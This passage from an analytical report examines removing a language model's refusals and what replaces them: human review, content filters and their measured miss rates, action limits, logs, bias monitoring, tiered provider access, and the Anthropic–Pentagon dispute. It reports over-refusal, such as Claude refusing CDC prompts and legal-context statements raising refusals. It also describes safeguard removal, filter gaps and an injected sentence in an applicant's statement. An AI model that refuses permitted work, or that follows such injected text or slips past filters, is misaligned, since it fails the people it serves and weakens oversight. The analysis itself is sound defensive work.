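The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people accept bad advice, because the four main applicants were about equally good. Participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a noticeably worse applicant, and no single recommendation looked wrong. The simulated AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the results do not show whether people would have accepted an obvious mistake. The participants also had no career or client at stake. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree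 about whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias.

But participants picked the unqualified applicant in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds, or 15%, although the advice never favoured that applicant. The researchers excluded those rounds. These mistakes suggest that many people were reading quickly and carelessly, as people in a busy office also do. Ties matter in real decisions too. The households ranked 95th and 105th for the housing office's 100 flats may be in almost equal need, and a caseworker who lets the model decide such cases will pass on its bias even though each choice is defensible.

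### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to look at the evidence itself. If an office handles 1,000 files a month and a caseworker spends 20 minutes reading each one, the work takes 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. At four minutes each, it takes 67 hours, but the caseworker reads mostly summaries. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that reviewers often have tight schedules and many cases (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). In an extreme version of this problem, American investigators found many car crashes in which driver-assistance software had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

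Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their experiment doesn't show how much extra time would help. More time may also do little if the reviewer has already seen the model's answer. Anchoring is a good reason to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. The hiring experiment did not test this, because the round without advice involved different applicants. It did test whether people chose differently after taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with high or low status. Choices that went against stereotypes rose by up to about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

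Adding a second reviewer does not solve the problem if both start from the same advice. ETS required two people to agree, but both knew that the software had flagged the recording. In the housing office, a better check would be to give some files to a caseworker without the summary or the ranking and compare the results. That takes longer, so the office could do this only for a sample.

Explanations and training do not reliably improve reviewers' decisions. Hoffmann notes that explanations of a model's output have sometimes made reviewers' biases worse. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it too much, while those who know more sometimes distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate.

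A reviewer must also be able to overrule the system without being punished. NarxCare, a tool that American doctors and pharmacists use, gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Its supplier presents the score as information only. But many states require doctors to consult the system before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states police can search its data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and that patients with chronic pain have struggled to get medicine they need.

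Formal authority to overrule a model is not enough by itself, however. American judges were free to ignore scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. But after an appeal reduced one defendant's sentence, the judge admitted that the score had pushed him towards a harsher one. The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 18,000 people and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, a pattern that a judge cannot see from one defendant's score.

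Whether human review prevents harm also depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In the AISI incident, the malicious code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval, so it would have stayed out even if the maintainer had ignored it. If the housing office's software sends offers unless a caseworker objects within two days, every offer on the list goes out when an overworked caseworker doesn't respond.

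People affected by a decision often notice errors that reviewers miss. The Arkansas patients knew that their hours had fallen even though their health had not changed. Hoffmann therefore recommends that deployers run complaint procedures with human review, because many people cannot afford a lawsuit. But people can only complain if they learn that something went wrong, and a household that never gets an offer may not know that a bad summary moved it down the list.

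### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and deciding when to overrule it, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems seem acceptable. In his view, giving a person the final say lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and lets the agency and the supplier blame that person when something goes wrong.

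Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a democratic say before the agency could go ahead. Human reviewers could still take part, but their presence would no longer count as proof of safety.

One objection is that weak review may still be better than none. Wilson's participants slightly resisted the most extreme advice, and the software maintainer stopped an attack. If an agency would use the same system either way, a reviewer who catches one error in ten does some good. Green's argument is stronger when the agency adopts the system because of the promise of review, since without that promise it might choose a better system or none.

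This is a likely situation with uncensored models. The housing office might justify removing its model's refusals by pointing out that caseworkers check every summary, even though it does not know how often they catch errors. It could measure this before the change by planting 50 summaries with known errors among a month's 1,000 files, without telling the caseworkers which ones, and correcting them before any offers went out. If the caseworkers found only 20, the office would know that its review misses more than half of such errors.

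## Can controls outside the model replace its refusals?

Besides human review, an organisation can limit who uses a model, filter requests and answers, restrict what the software does with an answer, keep logs, and compare decisions across groups. Some of these controls can replace refusals. Others address problems, such as discrimination, that refusals did little to prevent.

The Swiss court study gives a rough target for replacing refusals. After refusal removal, harmful requests to Llama succeeded 55.5% of the time instead of 14.5%. To get back to the earlier level, an outside control has to stop this share of the harmful answers:

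(55.5 − 14.5) / 55.5 = 73.9%

For the publicly available altered version that Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested, which had a success rate of 82.5%, the share is 82.4%.

This calculation assumes that the original model ran without a filter. If the organisation already had one, and it misses the same share of harmful answers from both versions, 3.8 times as many will still get past it from the altered model as from the original. To get back to the original level, the organisation would need a second control that stops about 74% of what the first one misses.

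Returning to the earlier level would not make a system safe, because providers' built-in safeguards are unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms did not reliably hold. The testing company Vals AI reached a similar conclusion about leading models and military targeting the same month, in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*.

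### Who can send a request

The first control is limiting who can use the model. The hypothetical housing office could give accounts only to its caseworkers. These limits don't depend on the content of a request, so they keep out strangers even when a filter would not recognise their requests as harmful. They also don't block legitimate work, as long as everyone who needs an account has one.

An altered model behind a login could do less harm than the original model open to the public. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates above, the original Llama would give harmful answers to one or two of those 10, and the altered version to five or six. If a login kept out the people who send eight of the 10, the altered version would receive two harmful requests and answer about one.

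Permissions don't stop a caseworker from looking up a former partner's file, or a thief from using a caseworker's password. They also don't cover people without accounts who write text that the model reads. An applicant could add a sentence to a personal statement telling the model to put their household first, and the model might follow it. Even an authorized caseworker can get a wrong or biased summary from the model.

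### What filters catch and miss

A request filter checks the text before the model receives it. It can stop an openly harmful request with little computation, but it misses innocent-looking requests that lead to harmful answers because it doesn't check the answer. An answer filter checks what the model wrote, whatever the user asked for, but it will miss text that is harmful only because of how someone uses it.

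*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of filters. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing safety tests, roughly half harmful and half harmless. The items included requests to a model, statements about social groups, and requests paired with answers. Each system had to decide whether to flag each item. The systems included four open models built as filters, which Hu compared on six of the seven tests.

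| Filter | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Altered Llama's harmful success rate behind this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% | 27.9% |

The last column is the altered Llama's 55.5% multiplied by each filter's miss rate. This calculation assumes that each filter would miss the same share of Llama's harmful answers as it did of Hu's items, which nobody has tested.

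On this estimate, only WildGuard and Aegis would bring the altered Llama back below 14.5%. Both figures probably overstate how well the filters work, because their developers trained each on data that overlaps with one of the tests. ShieldGemma's figure may understate its performance, because its policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed many items it was never meant to flag. An organisation concerned only with those four types might get much better results from it than the table shows.

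General-purpose models can also serve as filters, but they vary even more. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4-mini missed 19.4% of the harmful items and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones, which would meet the 74% target with fewer false alarms than WildGuard. But it runs on OpenAI's servers, and a court that keeps its files in-house can't send them there. Qwen2.5 32B, which a court could run itself, missed 8.7% and flagged 18.6%.

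Filters can do much worse on specialised material. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured false alarms on cases drawn from the rules of FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Llama Guard 2 flagged 74.7% of the harmless cases, Llama Guard 4 flagged 38.1%, and Amazon's Bedrock filter flagged 15.4%. Microsoft's Azure filter flagged none. A filter that never flags anything would get the same result, so a false alarm rate means little without the miss rate.

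Hu's items were all single short exchanges in English, so an office that processes long files in several languages has to measure both error rates on its own documents.

### Ten harmful requests in 10,000

About half of Hu's items were harmful, but in most offices harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a filter that detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would stop 9 harmful requests and block about 200 legitimate ones (2% of 9,990). This filter is better than any in the table, yet only about one in 23 of its alarms would be real, so the person who checks them may soon stop taking them seriously.

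At Hu's error rates, WildGuard would stop about nine of the ten harmful requests and block some 1,310 legitimate ones. ShieldGemma would stop five and block 380. Hu compares such filters by their average cost per request:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here FA is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags, Miss is the share of harmful requests that it misses, π is the share of all requests that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 10 in 10,000 requests are harmful, π is 0.001. By this measure, ShieldGemma is then the best of the four filters when λ is below about 64, Llama Guard 3 is best when λ is between about 64 and 350, and WildGuard is best above that.

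An office where a miss would only be embarrassing might sensibly choose a filter that misses half of all harmful requests. But if the model could help someone build a weapon, a miss might be many thousands of times worse than a false alarm, and the office should accept the 1,310 blocked requests or choose a different model.

False alarms will also mostly affect the work that led the organisation to remove the refusals. About 100 of the housing office's 1,000 monthly files describe violence or abuse. A filter that flags 2% of all files would flag 20 a month, probably nearly all from those 100. At the rate Llama refused summaries in the Swiss study, the original model would have refused only about seven, so the office would have more files blocked than before it removed the refusals.

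The office can avoid most of the damage by having the software send flagged files to a caseworker instead of blocking them. At 20 minutes a file, the 20 files would take about seven hours a month. But the office could have sent the seven refused files to a caseworker without changing the model.

### Layers that fail on the same cases

An organisation that finds one filter too weak may add another. Suppose two filters each detect 90% of harmful requests. Multiplying their miss rates (10% × 10%) suggests that only 1% will get past both. That is correct only if the second filter also detects 90% of the requests the first one missed, and it probably won't.

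Of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter misses 100. These are likely to be the difficult ones, for example because they contain no alarming words. If the second filter's developers trained it on similar examples, it may also do badly on these requests and catch only half. Then 50 get through, five times the 10 expected from multiplying the two filters' miss rates. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, the second adds no protection but can still add false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests, and they flag mostly different ones, the organisation loses almost 4% of its legitimate requests.

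Some evidence suggests that different filters miss some of the same content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three runtime filters with four filters that developers use to clean training data. Two of the runtime filters, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, gave similar verdicts, while Llama Guard's differed. All four training-data filters let through the same 2,948 sentences in the category of representation and toxicity. The study did not test filters used together, so it doesn't show how much protection a second one adds.

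To choose a second filter, a deployer can collect the harmful requests that the first one misses and test candidates on those alone. A candidate with a mediocre overall score could be the better choice if it catches what the first filter doesn't. Controls of different kinds are also less likely to fail together. For example, a stolen password gets a thief past the login but doesn't help disguise a harmful request, so a filter may still catch it.

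### What the software may do with an answer

Filters are even less reliable when the model takes actions instead of writing text. In *StepGuard* (2026), three open filters judged whether whole sequences of an agent's actions were safe. They were right 46.5% to 58.3% of the time on average, which is close to chance, while GPT-5.4 was right 83.0% of the time. The paper proposes a rival filter, so its comparison may be biased against existing ones, but the gap between them and GPT-5.4 is large.

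Checking each action just before it runs works better in simple cases. *OSGuard* (2026) tested how well models could classify a computer-use agent's actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. But some actions were dangerous only because of the state of the task, just as deleting a file is harmless unless it is the only copy. No model scored above 0.48 on those cases, where a perfect score is 1.

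A fixed limit doesn't require such judgements. If the housing office's software can write only to the ranking table, the model can't delete a file or contact a stranger, however badly it reasons. Without internet access, the UK AI Security Institute's agent could not have approached real people.

Fixed limits are therefore the best substitute for refusals when the danger comes from an action. They don't help when the text itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a poison, because the user can read it. They also don't catch a bad decision within the permitted range. For example, the model must be allowed to write to the ranking table, so it can still put the wrong family at the bottom.

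Limits on quantity can contain some of these mistakes. The office might let the software change at most 20 places in the list each day without a caseworker's approval. A sudden fault would then affect 20 households instead of 1,000 before anyone had to look, but a small, steady bias would stay under the limit.

### Referral to a person

The office could send only the doubtful cases to a caseworker. This depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which is only partly true. Hu tested this approach by setting aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if for a reviewer, and measuring the error rate on the rest. Gemma 2 9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% and Qwen2.5 32B's from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo 2's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

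Reviewing half the cases would also take the housing office about 167 hours of reading a month, at 20 minutes for each of 500 files. The experiments on biased hiring advice suggest that reviewers may still miss errors in the files they read.

All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. An office that sends every case below 80% confidence to a person would therefore send too few, because many of the cases above 80% should have scored lower. A simple statistical correction reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction doesn't change which cases have the lowest confidence, so it helps an office that uses a fixed threshold but not one that always reviews the half of cases with the lowest confidence. The office would have to redo the correction after removing a model's refusals, since Fafuła found that removing them can change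 the model's stated confidence.

Referral misses confident mistakes because those cases are never sent for review. Reviewing a small random sample of the confident cases would show the office how often this happens.

### What a log is good for

A log lets someone find out afterwards what happened and who else it affected, but it prevents nothing when the decision is made. For each file, the housing office would need to keep the request, the version of the model, the system prompt, the answer, any filter alarm, and what the caseworker did. Without the version and the system prompt, nobody could trace a fault like Grok's.

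Logs can also reveal misuse that no single request shows. A caseworker who looks up a woman's address once is probably doing their job, but one who looks it up every week may be stalking her. Similarly, Anthropic says it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks are spread over many requests.

These controls work only if somebody reads the logs promptly. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice its agent's behaviour. Deciding how long to keep the logs is also difficult. A family might complain six months after losing a flat, when a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. But a log of housing files contains addresses and accounts of abuse, so keeping it longer creates a new risk for the same families.

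### Why a filter can't find discrimination

A content filter never compares decisions, so it can't detect a gap between groups. Suppose an office receives applications from two equally qualified groups of 1,250 people, and selects 30% of the first (375 people) and 25% of the second (about 313). At equal rates, it would have selected about 62 more people from the second group. But it turns down more than 900 people in that group, and each of them may have received a courteous letter with a plausible reason, so neither a filter nor a careful reader could pick out the 62.

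Finding the gap takes a lot of cases. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from a significance level of 5%, which means that the test would report a gap in only 5% of cases where none exists. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For rates of 30% and 25%:

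n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

An office that decides 200 cases a month, split evenly between the groups, would need more than a year to collect that many. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many cases. A small court may never decide enough cases of one kind to detect a moderate bias this way.

Many organisations use a simpler check, the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb from American employment regulation. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example, 25% is 83% of 30%, so the gap passes, although 62 people lost out. The rule uses the ratio between the rates, not the difference. In the hypothetical housing office, 7% of applicants who needed an interpreter and 12% of the others got high places. That gap is also five percentage points, but it fails because 7% is only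 58% of 12%.

The rule also doesn't account for chance. If an employer interviews five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 60%, but one different decision in each group would make the numbers equal. In the housing office, with 1,000 applicants, a gap as large as that between 7% and 12% would arise by chance in only about one month in 100. A deployer should therefore use the ratio with a significance test and not treat a pass on either as proof of fairness.

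Monitoring can also produce false alarms. An office that tests for a gap every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if it treats everyone equally. It could require a stricter significance level or wait for the gap to appear again the next month. The office also can't measure a gap for any group unless it records which applicants belong to that group.

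Even a real gap could come from the city's rules, the caseworkers or a difference in need rather than the model. Running the same files twice with only the applicant's group changed isolates the model's effect. It also takes far fewer cases, because the two versions of each file are otherwise identical. That test belongs before launch, since monthly monitoring detects discrimination only after people have lost flats.

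An organisation needs this monitoring whether or not it removes refusals, so its cost should not count against an uncensored model in particular.

### A sentence about the court

Before it builds these layers around an altered model, an organisation can try to reduce the original model's refusals. The easiest way is to improve the system prompt. In the Swiss study, adding a sentence about the court halved Llama 3.3 70B's refusals. Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request.

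Newer evidence shows that such a sentence can backfire. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models that a lawyer could run on an office computer. Each model answered 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and sex, with and without an opening statement about the user, such as that they were legal counsel for a national supreme court. The statement significantly increased refusals in three of the four models. In two of those, it caused more refusals than openly telling the model to ignore its restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, hardly ever refused either way.

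The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. With the statement, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 19.0% to 40.3%. The rise was much larger in English (18.8% to 69.0%) than in German (25.6% to 28.5%). Apertus 8B's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused almost nothing, with or without the statement.

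The two studies do not quite contradict each other. Wuhrmann and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a large model what it was, while Kucherenko and colleagues told small models who the user was at the start of the request. Kucherenko and colleagues' result fits what Campbell and colleagues found about claims of permission in computer security. Perhaps models react badly to users' claims about themselves but not to descriptions of the model's role. Nobody has tested both kinds of statement on the same model, so the difference in model size could also explain the results.

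A court can find out in an afternoon whether the sentence helps its own model by running the same few hundred passages with and without it. If it doesn't help, the court has another reason to try a different model, since Kucherenko and colleagues found that Qwen3 and Gemma 4 almost never refused.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Providers can also lift the safeguards that get in the way of some customers' work and keep them for everyone else. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos, which doesn't have the cybersecurity filters, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. The company also planned a version for biology researchers with the biology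 and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

This arrangement shows how much a provider is willing to rely on controls outside the model. Anthropic considered the model safe enough for general release only with filters. The company says that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way past them, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. It also says that ruling out such a method completely is probably impossible. A court or housing office could not easily do this much testing.

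The filters raised false alarms, which the company deliberately accepted. It reported that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average was a poor guide to how often they affected some professions, as Fable 5's refusals of rare-disease cases showed. Customers most need an exception when their ordinary work resembles the dangerous uses that filters are meant to block.

For an organisation that qualifies, tiered access has advantages over refusal removal. Lifting a filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't cause the kind of shift in judgement that Fafuła measured. The provider also checks each customer's identity and can withdraw access if the customer misuses the model, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

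However, few organisations qualify. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of the current versions, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which doesn't help a criminal court or a housing office. Lifting a filter also doesn't remove refusals that come from the model's training. And the 30-day retention of all traffic is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep case files in-house.

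Customers with tiered access also depend on the provider's decisions. After the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then later restored it. The suspension would not have affected a court running an altered model on its own computers.

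## Who should decide what a model may refuse?

An organisation that relies on a provider's model must accept the provider's view of what the model is for, unless it can negotiate other terms. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to give up its remaining say over how the military used Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to exclude it from military work. Both sides had serious arguments, but often about different kinds of limit.

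### The demand for "any lawful use"

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's account of the uncontested facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Claude Gov came with a program that scored each prompt for risk, but the program couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for the military was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself.

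At first, Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude caused no dispute. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy in a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

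On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

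The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the law it relied on. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to pick any AI supplier but not to punish one for its opinions. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably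 appeal.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had ample reason to see a risk. In their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

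The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and it is hard to describe a company as an adversary while negotiating a contract with it. The law before the appeal court covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use.

But the judges saw the same events differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The D.C. Circuit majority counted refusals of government requests among its reasons to uphold the designation. Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem after learning of it. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad.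 In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, nobody had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The second designation stands unless the full court reverses this ruling too.

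By 10 September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow and that the first models tuned for military use were already in service. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to bring the work back.

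### A forbidden use is not a refusal

Anthropic's two limits were only contractual. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. If an officer had used Claude Gov to track Americans, the contract would not have made the model refuse. The model might have refused because of its training, or it might have complied.

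According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeal court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. That is a fair worry about refusals, but "any lawful use" terms do very little to address it, because a model can be free of contractual limits and still decline to discuss explosives. GPT-5.2 answered hardly any of the army veterans' questions, and signing a contract with such terms would not have changed that.

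The majority had a reason to connect the two. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and a company that strongly objects to a use could train a future model to refuse it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had said at the hearing that the models would be totally different in three months. The usual protection is testing, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it. An approved model doesn't change by itself. Tests can miss things, but that is true for any supplier's model. By the majority's reasoning, any provider that trains its models to refuse would seem to be a potential risk.

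A customer that wants fewer refusals has to ask for that separately, and the Pentagon apparently did. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document the news site obtained by suing for public records. The document lists "Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver, and defines them as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". Another document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on 6 February to a version of the contract with the same number.

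OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in the signed contract. OpenAI told The Intercept that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company. The government's handling of the documents makes these denials harder to judge. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days after that that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The contract update that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading for this part, but the government has blacked out the text beneath it.

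OpenAI's denial itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon, which is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models. The evidence that OpenAI agreed is weak. It is also unclear what the phrase meant. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it probably meant a model with little or no safeguards. It could also have meant a model that no longer refuses to answer a question about a field dressing just because the question contains the word "grenade". The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind, and it gives no number.

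A clause like that would be poor even for a customer with modest aims, because nobody could tell whether the supplier had met it. The hypothetical housing office's contract could instead include 200 sample files, many of them describing violence, and require the model to summarise at least 198. It could add 50 requests that the model must still refuse, such as a request to find out where a tenant's former wife now lives. It could also require the supplier to give notice before changing a filter, so that the office could run both sets of tests again.

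### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are essentially the same as Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI argues that its restrictions are easier to enforce because they don't rely on the contract alone. The models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and the company says it will not supply models without safety training.

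The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow are narrower than OpenAI's summary of them. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit does not apply where none of these requires it. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. But the passage it published gives a date for only one weapons policy, a January 2023 directive, which it cites for its testing requirements. If the Pentagon rewrote its rules on human control, the two sides could easily disagree about which version applied. The rest of the contract may settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

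OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance three days after signing. The system "shall not be intentionally used" to watch Americans, including by tracking them with data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. A ban on intentional surveillance would not cover one of Anthropic's objections, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

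Running a model only in the cloud makes it harder to use in some weapons, since a drone that has lost its connection can't consult it. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which seems too strong, because a model in the cloud could choose targets from aerial images and send the coordinates to a weapon hundreds of miles away. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and staff to catch that.

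Google and xAI have reportedly accepted the broad terms too and loosened some of their models' limits. How much control they have kept depends on who runs the filters and who may change them, and a phrase such as "any lawful use" doesn't specify either.

The arrangements differ most in what the provider can find out. The last row is for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who can see a forbidden use | Who can block it | What the provider can do afterwards |
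|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov before the designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon | End the agreement if it finds out, but not switch off the model |
| OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it | The Pentagon, and OpenAI through its filters and staff | The Pentagon and OpenAI | End the agreement and the service |
| An altered open-weight model on the Pentagon's own computers | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Very little |

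Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but Anthropic had no means of doing either. OpenAI, by its own account, can change its filters on a running system whenever it likes. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a supplier that had more technical control, so its real objection must have been to Anthropic's terms or to Anthropic itself. The two courts more or less agree on this but differ on whether the Pentagon's decision was lawful.

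### The case for elected governments

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. The strongest version of his argument is that defence policy should be democratically accountable. Voters can remove a government, legislatures can cut its budget and courts can review what it does. A company that may forbid lawful uses of a weapon or a database is also making defence policy, but none of them chose Amodei, and nobody can vote his company out if the policy is bad.

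Michael said in the lawsuit that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic suggested the Pentagon could call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing an incoming missile has no time to make that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. Even commentary in Lawfare, a publication on security law, granted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised some worrying questions about reliability.

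Governments can stop a use of AI, but they are much less reliable at letting anyone else see it. The military's uses are mostly secret, and The Intercept had to go to court to get a heavily redacted contract. The officials who decide that a use is lawful may also be the ones who want it, and the people affected may never learn enough to challenge them. Legality can also be a weak safeguard when the law is old. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans. An agency may not learn much from a broker's location records for one phone, but it can use a model to combine such records for millions of phones and identify who attends which church and who is seeing a divorce lawyer.

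The democratic argument establishes that a government need not buy a product whose terms it dislikes, but not that it may ruin a company for offering them. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If that is right, a provider that finds a serious fault in its model now has a reason to keep quiet about it.

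### What providers know, and what they merely believe

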